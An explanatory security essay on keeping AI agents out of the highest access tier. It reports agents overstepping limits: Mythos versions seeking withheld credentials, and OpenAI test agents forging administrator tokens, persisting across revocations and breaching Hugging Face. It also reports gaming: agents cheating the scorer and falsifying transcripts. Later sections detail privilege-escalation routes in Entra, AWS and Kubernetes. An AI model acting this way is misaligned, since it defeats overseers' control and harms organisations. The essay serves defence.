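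Models have also found such credentials outside tests designed for that purpose. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, describes earlier versions of that model searching for credentials and trying to extend their permissions. In several cases they accessed credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging, source code and Anthropic's own API. One version altered a running MCP server, a type of connector that an agent might use to work with Vault.

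Anthropic reports that its monitoring of the later Mythos 5.1 found violations in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (single pieces of model output). The violations were aimed at finishing the user's task, and Anthropic found no long-term effort to evade oversight. Monitoring real use avoids the artificial conditions of a test, but it counts only the behaviour that the monitors can detect.

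In early 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed agents at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the findings, says that none of the four companies had clear evidence of long-term power-seeking by agents in production. However, cheating was common, and at least 16 percent of successes on hard tasks involved it. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* adds that agents could plausibly start small deployments outside their developers' control, but could not make them withstand a determined effort to shut them down. A few months later, agents at one of the four companies tested part of that conclusion.

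### Agents that issued themselves new credentials

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to document an agent extending its own credentials to avoid being stopped. The closest case occurred at OpenAI that summer, when agents gave themselves administrator access to a server and lost it, and later agents obtained it again.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in sandboxes without internet access but could download software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran for them. They had a shared credential with limited permissions. Artifactory also issues its own tokens, so anyone who controls it can issue them.

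| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents exploit a flaw in how Artifactory renews tokens, receive one with administrator rights and create two administrator accounts |
| 27 June | OpenAI's staff trace a security alert to the test and let it continue |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI takes the server offline, revokes the agents' credentials and brings a rebuilt server into use |
| 9 July | Agents obtain tokens valid for a year, but fail to become administrators |
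| 13 July | Agents break into the rebuilt server and copy the key that signs administrator tokens |
| 19 July | Agents running on a different model find the key and create a new administrator token |
| 20 July | OpenAI removes 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |

The first step directly broke renewal separation, because an agent asked the server to renew a limited token and received one with far more access. The two new accounts gave the agents access that did not depend on that token.

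OpenAI first responded, sensibly, by closing the flaw and removing the shared credential from new tests. But after the tests resumed on 7 July, agents found another flaw in the same product. They then copied the signing key, which gave them the control over an issuer that the SolarWinds attackers had sought. OpenAI observes that the agents on 19 July did not need to keep a hidden program on the server, because they could generate new administrator credentials at any time.

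Those agents got the key from earlier agents, which had stolen it and left it, along with the code for forging tokens, in a part of the server that anyone could read. Even if an operator had stopped every agent involved in the theft, the later agents would still have had the same power. They then took control of a computing cluster and reached tokens for the services that manage OpenAI's cloud secrets and permissions.

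Between 11 and 13 July, agents also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used users' credentials already exposed on the internet and eventually gained administrator-level access to parts of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI.

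#### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI gave outside researchers about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning, which is unusually good evidence about motive. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board on the package server. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

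Many of these agents had impossible tasks. In OpenAI's evaluations, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but in both accounts the agents sought access because it could help them pass.

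The agents do not seem to have valued their continued operation for its own sake. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, describes "sacrificial" agents that deliberately ended their runs so that the others could learn what the scorer did with a submission. Some agents also falsified parts of their transcripts, nearly always to deceive the scorer rather than a human reader.

This fits Omohundro's theoretical argument, which treats access as a means to an end. An agent that sees access this way will give it up when that serves its goal better, but might keep it against an operator's wishes if the task required it. Whether these agents would have resisted an operator is unknown, because OpenAI did not tell them to stop and then watch what they did. It revoked credentials on 5 July, but the agents that later regained administrator access came from new test runs and had their own tasks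 to complete.

The messages were also a form of manipulation, though no attacker was involved. An agent working alone would find the board, read about other agents' methods and change its approach. OpenAI lists the messages among the causes of the incident, along with the impossible tasks and the models' persistence. An organisation that runs several agents on shared infrastructure may therefore have to treat text its own agents write as untrusted.

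The evidence on motive is limited. The outside researchers studied almost only the period from 7 to 13 July, so their findings don't cover the new administrator token of 19 July, and the explanation for it comes from OpenAI's report. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

#### How far the case applies to operations agents

OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full ability to attack software, and most of the activity came from an internal model trained to be highly persistent. In a later evaluation, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. An ordinary operations agent should be much less likely to behave this way. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company* reports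 that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI's test.

The agents at OpenAI started with permission to download packages and had to find unknown flaws to get further. An agent that administers a credential issuer starts with the access they broke in to obtain. It can create an account or sign a token without special skill at attacking software, and it might do so without any hostile purpose if a new credential would get a stalled task moving.

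Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alert of 27 June, which came more than three weeks before OpenAI stopped the tests. Staff correctly identified the source as agents using the package server to move through the network, but judged that the run could continue. A short time-to-live (TTL) on the agents' access would not have helped during those weeks, because nobody had yet decided to let it lapse.

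Once OpenAI decided to act, it stopped the tests and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July it had shut down the known workloads that used the internal model's family and locked away the files needed to run them. On 29 July it found one more copy still running.

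## Keeping agents out of the highest access tier

The package server that OpenAI's agents took over also issued tokens, which made it far more powerful than its everyday job suggested. Companies with Windows networks have long handled such machines by ranking computers and accounts according to what each one controls, and keeping everyday accounts away from the top rank. Microsoft has begun to apply the same idea to AI agents, which cannot be made Global Administrators in Entra.

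### Ranking systems by what they control

Microsoft first used this method to protect Active Directory, the software that stores accounts and checks logins on many Windows networks. An administrator who logs in to an infected laptop may leave a credential in its memory, and an attacker who copies that credential can control every account in the company. Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* therefore divides administrators into three groups. Tier 0 manages the directory, Tier 1 manages servers and applications, and Tier 2 manages workstations. Tier 0 administrators cannot log in to ordinary servers or workstations, and Tier 1 administrators cannot log in to workstations. Someone who manages both the directory and ordinary servers needs two accounts.

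Access tiers rank systems by how much control they give over other systems, not by the value of the data they hold. A payroll database may hold more sensitive data than the directory, but whoever controls the directory decides who can open the payroll database. Loder (2017), in *Securing Privileged Access for the AD Admin*, therefore counts indirect as well as direct control when deciding what belongs to Tier 0, and advises against letting an ordinary identity-management system manage Tier 0 accounts. An agent that administers access would often take over the work of such a system.

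Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* later replaced the three tiers with "planes" that also cover cloud services:

| Original tier | Current model | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | Control plane | Identity systems and anything else that decides who gets access |
| Tier 1 | Management plane | Company-wide tools for running computers and software |
| Tier 1 | Data and workload plane | Individual applications, their data and their administration |
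| Tier 2 | Access pathways | The routes by which people and programs reach all of these |

Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* adds AI agents to the last row, alongside people and programs.

In both models, a lower level must never control a higher one, whether through an attack or the abuse of a legitimate process, because each level has its own standard of protection. Many people use help-desk accounts on ordinary laptops with email open. If one of those accounts can reset a directory administrator's password, an attacker only has to break into that account to gain control of the directory.

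The clean source principle determines which systems and accounts belong to the top tier. According to Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy*, anything that controls an object is a security dependency of that object and must be at least as trustworthy. This also applies to the dependencies themselves, so the top tier includes any backup system that can restore the directory and any account that can change that backup system.

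The security company SpecterOps makes BloodHound Enterprise, a product that works out who is in the top tier. As SpecterOps' *Tier Zero Members* explains, it starts from a default set of objects, plus any that the customer has marked by hand. It then adds the members of privileged groups and roles, and the containers and cloud subscriptions that control what it has already found. In the notation of the earlier search for escalation paths, the general idea is:

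*T*₀ = {systems that issue credentials or can change every policy}

*T*ₖ₊₁ = *T*ₖ ∪ {*i* : *i* can assume, edit or run code as some *j* in *T*ₖ}

Unlike the earlier search, which worked outwards from the agent, this one works back from the top. In the company with five identities, it begins with {Issuer, Admin}. The first pass adds Deploy, which can edit Issuer's trust policy. The second adds Report, which can assume Deploy, and the third adds Agent, which can change the code that runs as Report. All five identities therefore belong to the top tier, including Agent, whose only permission is to update a reporting function. If the company stops Report from assuming Deploy, the top tier shrinks to Issuer, Admin and Deploy.

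Most companies would probably find more in their highest access tier than they expected. SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025) describes violations of the principle as constant in modern companies. An organisation that wants to keep agents out of the tier therefore has to calculate what belongs to it first, because a list of people with "administrator" in their job title will miss much of it.

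### What controls the agent

If an agent does belong to the top tier, so does everything that can change what it does.

Anyone who administers the machine an agent runs on can read the agent's tokens or replace its software. *Enterprise Access Model (2/2)*, by the consultancy Wavestone, makes the same argument about human administrators. It places their workstations in the control plane and, for riskier work, recommends isolated, dedicated machines with limited internet access. An agent on a shared computing cluster falls far short of that standard, because any engineer who can deploy software to the cluster can in effect do whatever the agent can.

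The agent's instructions often sit in a code repository, where anyone who can approve changes to them can redirect the agent. Its memory needs the same protection as its instructions. The default AgentCore role let agents change each other's memory, so if one agent with that role had been in the top tier, every other agent with the role would have been in it too.

The same applies to the agent's tools. *Identity Security Insights 26.05*, BeyondTrust's release notes for a product that maps access, describes new entries for Google's Vertex agents that show which roles can modify each agent's tools and data stores. BeyondTrust gives the example of a role that can quietly add a tool that leaks data.

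The text an agent reads is harder to fit into the scheme. Pasquini and colleagues showed that a stranger can steer an operations agent through a web server's logs. On a strict reading of the clean source principle, every visitor to the company's website would then be a security dependency of the directory. A misleading support ticket can fool a human administrator too, and companies don't place their customers in Tier 0 for that reason. But an administrator who reads a strange remedy in a log can phone a colleague, and fooling one administrator does not fool all the others, whereas copies of the same model are likely to fall for the same text.

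An organisation cannot control how an agent interprets a log file as reliably as it can lock down a host, a repository or a list of tools. This is the best argument for treating agents differently from the people whose work they take over.

The tier model's login restrictions also keep powerful credentials off weakly protected machines. This matters for agents because one that manages the directory and then cleans up test servers would carry its tokens and memory from the first job to the second.

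### What Entra refuses to give an agent

Microsoft says that many of Entra's powerful functions assume "a human administrator with careful intent", and that an agent with the same power could do unexpected and far-reaching damage. Entra therefore treats agent identities differently from other accounts.

Microsoft publishes a list of the Entra administrative roles that an agent may hold. A version from June 2026 contains 84 roles, including Global Reader, Exchange Administrator and Teams Administrator. It omits Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator and User Administrator, and Entra rejects attempts to assign those roles to agents. Agents also cannot join the special groups that Entra uses to assign roles.

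That version of the page also barred agents from custom roles, which are sets of permissions an organisation defines itself. According to EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, agents can now hold custom roles but still cannot hold privileged administrator roles. An organisation can therefore build a narrow role for an agent when no built-in role fits. It can also build a role that is too broad and give it a harmless-sounding name, so a reviewer has to check the permissions as well as the name.

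In Entra, an agent can receive any permission to Microsoft Graph that Microsoft has not blocked. Graph is the programming interface through which software manages Microsoft's cloud services. In May 2026, Microsoft listed 59 blocked permissions, including those to manage all applications, change any user and reset passwords. Even a Global Administrator cannot consent to these on an agent's behalf, so an organisation's staff cannot approve them just to get an agent working.

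An allowlist is safer than a blocklist because a role or permission that Microsoft forgets to list stays closed to agents rather than open to them.

### Testing 1,041 permissions

Compass Security checked how well the blocks work in research it published in June 2026. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions, belonging to 79 different services, to an agent identity. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. The ratio says little, since many permissions only let a program read something minor. But Compass rated six of the permissions that Entra allowed as dangerous or relevant to Tier 0. Microsoft's own list blocks permissions with similar effects:

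| Allowed in Compass's test | What it permits | Similar permission that Microsoft blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Application.ReadUpdate.All | Changing existing applications, including their credentials | Application.ReadWrite.All |
| RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory | Assigning Entra roles | RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory |
| RoleEligibilitySchedule.ReadWrite.Directory | Making an identity eligible to activate a role | RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory |
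| PrivilegedAccess.ReadWrite.AzureADGroup, and two related permissions for assignment and eligibility | Managing time-limited membership of groups | GroupMember.ReadWrite.All |

Compass points out the match in the first row. An agent with Application.ReadUpdate.All cannot create an application, as it could with the blocked permission, but it can add a credential to an existing one. Adding a credential is more useful for gaining lasting access, because existing applications already have permissions. In Compass's demonstration between two test organisations, an agent identity in one of them added a secret, valid for a year, to an existing application. An agent that did this would keep the application's access long after its own token expired.

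The permission in the second row allowed the attack in which Compass made a blueprint's owner a Global Administrator. Entra's limits on the roles an agent may hold would have stopped the agent from taking that role itself, but they don't cover the roles it may assign to others.

Compass only showed that Entra would grant the other four permissions, and did not use them in an attack.

Microsoft's list also omits Policy.ReadWrite.ConditionalAccess, which lets a program edit the rules on who may sign in and under what conditions. Entra might still refuse to grant this permission to an agent, but an organisation should check, because an agent that can edit those rules might be able to lock out its supervisors or exempt itself.

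Compass found no limits on the roles an agent can hold in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform, which has a separate permission system from Entra. An agent could become an Owner, with full control of the Azure resources in question. Microsoft's guidance recommends Azure roles for agents and gives the sensible example of letting one agent read one key vault. But if an agent is Owner of a whole subscription, and the program that holds its blueprint credential and requests its tokens runs there, the agent can take over that program and use it to renew its tokens. Entra's blocks would not prevent this, because the agent never needs an Entra role.

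Compass did the research in about two weeks, on a product that was changing quickly, and did not examine sign-in rules for agents, which might have stopped some of the attacks. Microsoft may have since blocked some of the six permissions, but the general weakness would remain because Entra offers several permissions for the same operation and Microsoft has to block each by name.

### The AI Administrator role

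Microsoft's June list allows an agent to hold the AI Administrator role in Entra. But in Compass's tests, that role could make every change tried on an agent blueprint, including adding the credentials that give access to the blueprint's agents.

Other documentation supports both points. Microsoft's *AI Admin RBAC updates* (2026), a March notice to customers, announces that AI Administrators can create, change and delete agents and manage their credentials. EntraDiff's *Ai Administrator* (2026) records that by late June the role's official description covered the full lifecycle of agent identities and blueprints, including restoring deleted ones. EntraDiff's log shows later edits to the page about custom roles, but none that removes AI Administrator from the list of allowed roles.

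An agent with this role could presumably add a credential to its own blueprint and keep getting tokens after its operator stops supplying them. It might also be able to restore a blueprint that an operator deleted. This is an inference. Semperis gave the role to an agent user, and Compass tested what the role can do to a blueprint, but nobody appears to have published a test in which an agent used the role to preserve its own access. Entra may have a further check that stops an agent from doing so, since it already denies agents the main Graph permission for editing blueprints.

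Agent ID Administrator, the other role that passed all of Compass's blueprint tests, is not on the list of roles an agent may hold. The most likely explanation is that AI Administrator gained power over agents' credentials after it was put on the list, and its listing wasn't changed. In a March 2026 version of the role reference, Microsoft still described AI Administrator as a role for running its Copilot assistant and related services, with no power over agents' credentials.

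An organisation can settle the question in an afternoon by giving an agent the role in a test environment and having it try to add a secret to its own blueprint. Until then, it is safer not to give the role to any agent. According to the March notice, an AI Administrator cannot approve application permissions for Microsoft Graph. But an agent that can add credentials to other blueprints does not need new permissions, because it can use those the other agents already have.

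### A role that reached beyond agents

Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role so that someone could manage agents without managing anything else. In February 2026, Noa Ariel, a researcher at the identity security company Silverfort, found that a user with only this role could become the owner of almost any application's identity in the organisation, including those unrelated to AI. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes how the new owner could then add a credential and sign in as the application. In Silverfort's demonstration, the application had the Global Administrator role, so the user gained that role's access.

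Silverfort suspects the cause was how Microsoft had built agent identities. Entra stores some of them as a special kind of service principal, the record that represents an application within an organisation. The role let its holder change the owners of agents, and Entra apparently did not check whether the service principal being changed belonged to an agent.

About 99 percent of the customer environments that Silverfort examined had at least one service principal with powerful permissions, so almost any organisation that used the Agent ID Administrator role would have had something for an attacker to take over. A little over half already used agent identities, but few had assigned the role yet. Entra's administration pages did not mark the role as privileged, though the documentation did, so some organisations might have assigned it without much thought.

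Silverfort reported the problem on 1 March, and Microsoft had fixed it everywhere by 9 April, two weeks before the findings became public, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Entra ID’s New AI Agent Roles Could Be Abused*. Someone with the role who tries to change the owner of an unrelated service principal now gets an error.

The flaw did not let agents into the top tier directly, because Entra does not allow an agent to hold this role. But while it lasted, anyone who assigned roles to tiers from their official descriptions would have put this one in the wrong tier. Some of the 84 roles that agents may hold could have similar flaws. Compass mentions that one of these roles, Windows 365 Administrator, can manage security groups by design. Companies often use those groups to control access.

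### Whether the job survives

One objection to these restrictions is that an identity agent without access to identity systems has nothing left to do. This is largely true at present for one important job, disabling stolen accounts. To do this in Entra, a security operations agent would need either the User Administrator role or a stronger one, which agents may not hold, or the Graph permission to enable and disable accounts, which Microsoft also blocks for agents. Microsoft acknowledges that an agent that needs to write to the directory may have no suitable built-in role, and suggests Graph permissions instead, though these are also limited.

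Keeping agents out of the highest access tier interferes less with other jobs. AWS's DevOps agent can repair most of a customer's cloud resources with almost no access to identity services. Microsoft (2025) reports that it reworked its own Microsoft 365 applications to remove broad access. For example, an application that used to need permission to read every SharePoint site now gets permission for particular sites. Broad access is often a convenience that nobody has removed yet. However, this example concerns reading documents, so it is much weaker evidence about changing accounts, a job that itself requires powerful permissions.

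Work moved from Global Administrator to a narrower role may still belong in the top tier. Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Roles to Manage AI* recommends AI Administrator, Agent ID Administrator and Security Administrator as substitutes for Global Administrator in managing AI. This is good advice for people, since each role can do less than a Global Administrator, but two of the three can add credentials to blueprints and so can act as every agent in the organisation. Google Cloud's *Securing Identities in the Microsoft Cloud* criticises Microsoft's "privileged" label for ignoring how much of an organisation a role covers and whether it offers a path to a higher one. TrustedSec's *Securing Entra ID Administration* counts nine Entra roles as Tier 0, including Application Administrator, whose holders can add a credential to an application and then act as it.

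A better test is to recalculate the top tier with the new permission included. If the agent stays outside that tier, the task can move to a lower one.

### Dividing the work

Many tasks that fail this test would pass it with a narrower target. Microsoft already divides password resets this way among human administrators. A Helpdesk Administrator can reset passwords for ordinary users and other help-desk staff, but only stronger roles can reset them for every administrator. According to Microsoft, an organisation can also limit a role to a single resource or to one administrative unit (a chosen group of accounts).

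Whether an account is ordinary depends on what it controls. The owner of a blueprint may have no administrative role, but an agent that can reset the owner's password can take over the blueprint's agents. The list of accounts an agent may touch must therefore exclude the owners of powerful applications as well as administrators.

A task may also be safer if the agent can perform it in only one direction. An agent that can disable accounts but not enable them cannot undo its own shutdown. In Entra, an agent's human sponsor can likewise disable the agent but needs an owner or administrator to re-enable it. The Graph permission for user accounts covers both disabling and enabling, which helps explain why Microsoft blocks it for agents. An agent's permission to disable accounts should still cover only some accounts, since an agent with false information could otherwise lock out the whole workforce,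 including its supervisors.

Narrower roles for this work may be coming. EntraDiff's *Whats New* (2026) records that Microsoft added a role called Entra SOC Identity Responder in June 2026. The name suggests it is meant for security staff who deal with stolen accounts. It is not among the 84 roles in the June list for agents.

Applied to common identity work, the test gives roughly this division:

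| Task | Can it move below the top tier? |
|---|---|
| Reviewing who has access, and finding unused permissions | Yes, if the agent cannot read secrets along the way |
| Assigning licences and ordinary group memberships | Yes, if the groups give no access to top-tier systems |
| Rotating one application's database password | Yes, if the password opens nothing in the top tier |
| Resetting passwords or disabling stolen accounts for ordinary staff | Yes, for a fixed list of accounts that control nothing in the top tier |
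| Repairing an application's permissions during an outage | Sometimes, if the agent can change only that application's access to its own data |
| Adding credentials to applications or blueprints | Only for those with little power, and never for the agent's own |
| Disabling an administrator's account | No, because the agent could disable the people who would stop it |
| Assigning administrator roles or editing sign-in rules | No |
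| Replacing signing keys, or changing trusted issuers and roots | No |
| Restoring or patching the identity system itself | No |

The rows marked "no" cover a small part of an identity team's daily work, judging by the requests such teams get, though no published study seems to have measured the share. An agent can still investigate these cases and draft the change for someone else to make.

Keeping agents out of the top tier is mainly a disadvantage in emergencies. If an attacker takes over an administrator's account at night, an agent in the top tier could disable the account within seconds, while an excluded agent has to wake someone up. The attacker may do a lot of damage in the meantime. But an agent that can disable administrators is also a tempting target, and its mistakes would be among the hardest to reverse. Most organisations would do better to pay for an on-call rota, at least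 while agents remain as easy to mislead as the published tests suggest.

### Agents that borrow a person's access

Microsoft warns in its guidance on privileged access that strict limits can also push people into working around them. Entra's blocks are simple to work around because they apply to agent identities, and Microsoft's *What are agent identities* explains that an agent can also act on behalf of a person, with rights that the person has delegated to it. For example, an administrator might let a coding assistant work in a session already signed in as Global Administrator. The assistant then has top-tier access, even though no agent identity holds a top-tier role.

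Entra covers part of this gap. An agent that acts for someone through the official channel still needs delegated permissions, and Entra blocks one that would let it do whatever that person can do in the directory. But sign-in rules for agent identities do not apply to this traffic, because Entra treats the person as the one signing in, so an organisation has to apply rules to the people instead. The blocks also do not cover an agent that runs under an ordinary application's identity. In September 2026 Microsoft began automatically moving agents built with Copilot Studio to agent identities, which removes this exception for that product.

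None of these measures restricts an assistant that types commands in an administrator's own terminal, as the coding assistant in HashiCorp's Vault tutorial could. The original tier model addresses this by giving administrators two accounts. They can use agents freely from the everyday account and keep the top-tier account for a separate machine with no agent installed.

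## Limits that the agent cannot edit

One careless line in a policy can give even an agent below the top tier far more access than its job needs. AWS tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, because it chooses its tools as it runs. AWS recommends giving agents short-lived credentials and a ceiling, which limits what an identity can do regardless of any other permissions it receives. If an agent administers access, a ceiling helps only if the agent cannot raise it.

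### Three ceilings in AWS

A permissions boundary is a policy that an administrator attaches to one user or role to limit the permissions it can have. The boundary grants no permissions itself. Suppose a role's ordinary policy lets it restart servers and read secrets, while its boundary allows restarting servers and editing network routes. The role can only restart servers, because both policies allow that. If someone later gives it full administrator rights, it can also edit routes, but it still can't read secrets.

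Large companies often divide their AWS work among many accounts and group them in an organisation, which they run from one management account. A service control policy (SCP) limits what users and roles can do in the accounts it covers, and permissions from an ordinary account alone are not enough to edit it. An SCP does not restrict the management account or an agent that works there.

A session policy limits a single session. A program that assumes a role can send a session policy with its request, and the temporary credentials it receives allow only what both the role and the policy permit. Nobody can widen the policy afterwards. But the program that makes the request chooses the policy, so an agent that assumes the role directly can leave it out. The policy limits an agent only if another program makes the request and gives the agent the narrowed credentials.

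The ceilings combine by intersection:

effective permissions = role's policy ∩ boundary ∩ SCP ∩ session policy

In this example, the role's own policy allows all four actions and each ceiling blocks a different one:

| Action | Boundary | SCP | Session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a network route | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Restart a server | Allows | Allows | Omits | Refused |
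| Read a secret | Allows | Denies | Allows | Refused |
| Create a user | Omits | Allows | Allows | Refused |

An agent that could edit the role's own policy would gain nothing here. If it could also edit the boundary, it could create users, but the SCP would still stop it from reading secrets.

As an exception to the formula, a bucket policy that names a user or role session in the same account allows an action even if the boundary omits it, just as it does despite an emptied policy. An SCP still blocks the action, and so does a boundary that explicitly denies it.

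### An agent that may create roles

Platform engineering agents often need to create a role for each new application. Without a limit on the permissions of the roles it creates, such an agent could create a role with administrator rights and assume it. Companies have long faced the same problem with junior administrators, and AWS's permissions boundaries can set this limit.

Suppose a company writes a boundary called Limit and attaches it to the agent's role. Limit allows the ordinary work of building applications and contains four rules about roles:

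1. Its holder may create a role only with Limit attached.
2. It may change the permissions of a role only if that role carries Limit.
3. It may not remove or replace any role's boundary.
4. It may not edit Limit itself.

If the agent tries to create a role called Helper without a boundary, AWS rejects the request. If it creates Helper with Limit and then gives it full administrator rights, AWS accepts the change, but Helper can do only what Limit allows. Because the rules are part of Limit, any role that Helper creates must also carry Limit, and so must every later role in the chain. If the company had put the rules only in the agent's ordinary policy, they would not have applied to Helper, which could then have created a role without Limit.

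The fourth rule, which is easy to overlook, stops the agent from editing the boundary itself. Many roles can share one boundary, so an agent that could edit it could raise the maximum permissions of all of them without changing any role. AWS keeps earlier versions of a policy, so the rule also has to stop the agent from restoring an older, broader version.

Limit controls what the roles can do but not how long they last, whereas Vault's explicit maximum TTL controls only how long a token lasts. The agent could create Helper with the same rights as itself and let an outside account assume it. Helper would still work after the agent's last token expired, so renewal separation would fail even though nobody had gained a new permission. AWS's condition on boundaries also doesn't cover edits to trust policies or new access keys for users, so the company has to restrict those separately.

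A company can let the agent create roles only under a fixed path, a prefix in the role's full name. It can then prepare an SCP that denies every action to roles under that path, to apply when it stops the agent. This would also cut off applications that use those roles, which may be acceptable for a test environment but not for a shop's payment system. In production, it would be better for another program to create the roles from a template, with the agent supplying only the application's name and the resources the application needs.

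### The Kubernetes rule against granting more than one has

Kubernetes has a ceiling built into its permission system. A role in Kubernetes is a list of permissions, and a binding gives the role to a person or to a service account, which is an identity for a program. Kubernetes checks both kinds of change:

change allowed = the role's permissions ⊆ the caller's permissions, or the caller has a special exemption

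The scope must match as well. Software in a Kubernetes cluster runs in partitions called namespaces, and someone who can read logs in only one namespace cannot grant the right to read them across the cluster. An agent that can manage roles, read logs and restart programs in a namespace called "shop" can give a colleague permission to read logs there, but it cannot create a role that allows reading the namespace's secrets unless it can already read them.

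The exemptions are two permissions, "escalate" and "bind". Escalate lets a caller add permissions it lacks to a role. If the agent already holds that role, it gains them at once. Bind lets a caller assign an existing role without having its permissions, so an agent that can bind the cluster administrator role can make itself an administrator.

An agent that sets up access for other teams may need the bind or escalate permission, because otherwise it would have to hold every permission it grants. Bind is usually the safer choice because an administrator can restrict it to named roles, such as the standard role for viewing a namespace, and people can review those roles in advance. Restricting escalate to a named role is less useful, since the agent can still add any permission to that role.

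Like Limit, the Kubernetes rule prevents escalation but does not ensure that access ends. An agent that can create service accounts and request tokens for them could grant its own permissions to a second account and continue under that identity. The rule also checks only changes to roles and bindings. If the agent can start programs in a namespace, it can usually run one under any service account there, much as PassRole allows in AWS. A company that relies on the rule still needs to run the search for escalation paths.

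### What the AWS DevOps Agent's policy leaves open

AWS's DevOps Agent combines several of these limits. In June 2026, AWS said the agent's tools could not change resources, apart from opening tickets and support cases. According to AWS's *What's new*, the agent gained "directed actions" on 25 August, operations that an operator explicitly asks it to perform. Actions that create or change resources are off by default. To use them, a company must switch them on and register a separate role for each account.

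AWS supplies a ready-made policy for that role. It allows everything except nine services:

- IAM itself, and the service that issues temporary credentials
- staff sign-in, and the directory of users behind it
- Cognito identity pools, which give AWS credentials to an application's users
- Roles Anywhere, which gives AWS credentials to machines that present a certificate
- account settings, organisations, and the sharing of resources between accounts

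The AWS policy then adds back eight actions that only read or decode information, such as listing roles.

Leaving out IAM is a strong limit, because the agent cannot use this role to create a user, edit a role's policy or change its own boundary. But the policy only omits the nine services and does not deny them, so an administrator could still allow IAM changes by attaching a second policy to the same role. The policy also allows every service that AWS adds later, unless AWS excludes it. At its 2026 re:Invent conference, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which gives each agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). If that service's actions have their own prefix, the agent's policy would allow them until AWS added a tenth exclusion.

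Many services outside the nine can also lead to credentials or change who has access:

| Service still under the ceiling | What the policy alone would allow |
|---|---|
| Secrets Manager and Parameter Store | Reading other identities' passwords and keys |
| Lambda and Systems Manager | Running code under roles that functions and machines already have |
| CloudFormation | Changing resources through a role already attached to a stack |
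| S3 storage and the key management service | Editing resource policies, including those that admit other accounts |
| Directory Service and Cognito user pools | Resetting passwords in directories that people use to sign in |
| The managed Kubernetes service | Making an identity an administrator of a cluster |
| Private Certificate Authority | Issuing certificates that other systems accept as proof of identity |
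| CloudTrail | Switching off the record of what the agent did |

The entry for Kubernetes bypasses the rule in the previous section because AWS decides whether a caller may grant this access by checking the caller's AWS permissions, not what the caller can do inside the cluster.

Certificates can also let the agent bypass one of the nine exclusions. The policy stops the agent from administering Roles Anywhere, but machines get credentials from that service by presenting a certificate rather than by holding an AWS permission. If a company has configured Roles Anywhere to trust its private certificate authority, an agent that can issue certificates from that authority might be able to obtain a role's credentials without any permission for Roles Anywhere.

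The nine exclusions also don't name the DevOps Agent's own service. The write actions AWS lists for that service include updating the identity provider for the web application where operators work. With the ready-made policy alone, the agent could change how the people who approve its actions sign in. It could not give itself a more powerful role this way, because AWS requires the PassRole permission for that, which belongs to IAM.

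### Narrower limits on each action

The agent can normally use only some of the permissions in its role's policy. According to AWS's guide to directed actions, which Takayama quotes, the role sets the maximum permissions, and three further limits apply.

First, AWS maintains a list of supported actions, and the agent cannot perform anything that is missing from it. An operator also has to approve each change. AWS then issues temporary credentials with a session policy that covers only the approved operation and the resources it affects. If an operator approves a new network route, for example, the credentials work only for adding that route:

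permissions for one action = role's policy ∩ supported actions ∩ approved operation

The last limit is a set of refusals that apply even if the role's policy allows the operation and the operator approves it. The agent does not delete resources, so operators have to do that with their own credentials. It does not change permissions boundaries, because those exist to constrain it. It also refuses any operation that passes a role to a service, such as launching a machine with a role attached. AWS's ready-made policy already leaves out IAM, so the last two refusals are a backup there. They are more useful to a company that writes its own, broader policy.

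In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) tested the arrangement on two demonstration faults. In the first, a deleted firewall rule had made a database unreachable. The agent found the cause and proposed restoring the rule, but could not restore it because the action was not on AWS's list, even though the role's policy allowed it. In the second, a missing network route had cut off an application. The operator pressed "Approve", the agent added the route, and the application recovered.

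An earlier test suggests that the limits hold even when a customer grants the role too many permissions. Takayama (2026), in *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*, attached AWS's full administrator policy to the role and asked the agent to query some logs. The query ran but could not save its results, because writing to storage was still blocked. These are single trials by one user who was not trying to break the controls, but they do show that AWS enforces narrower permissions than the role's policy grants.

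AWS maintains the list, so an agent in a customer's account cannot edit it, but the customer cannot stop AWS from extending it. In June, the agent could not read certain database tables even with the customer's permission. In July, it could, because AWS had widened its limits. In early August, AWS extended the permissions that customers may add to cover its entire standard read-only policy, and later that month it added the first write actions. A company that reviewed the agent in June would have approved a much less capable product than the one it was running by autumn.

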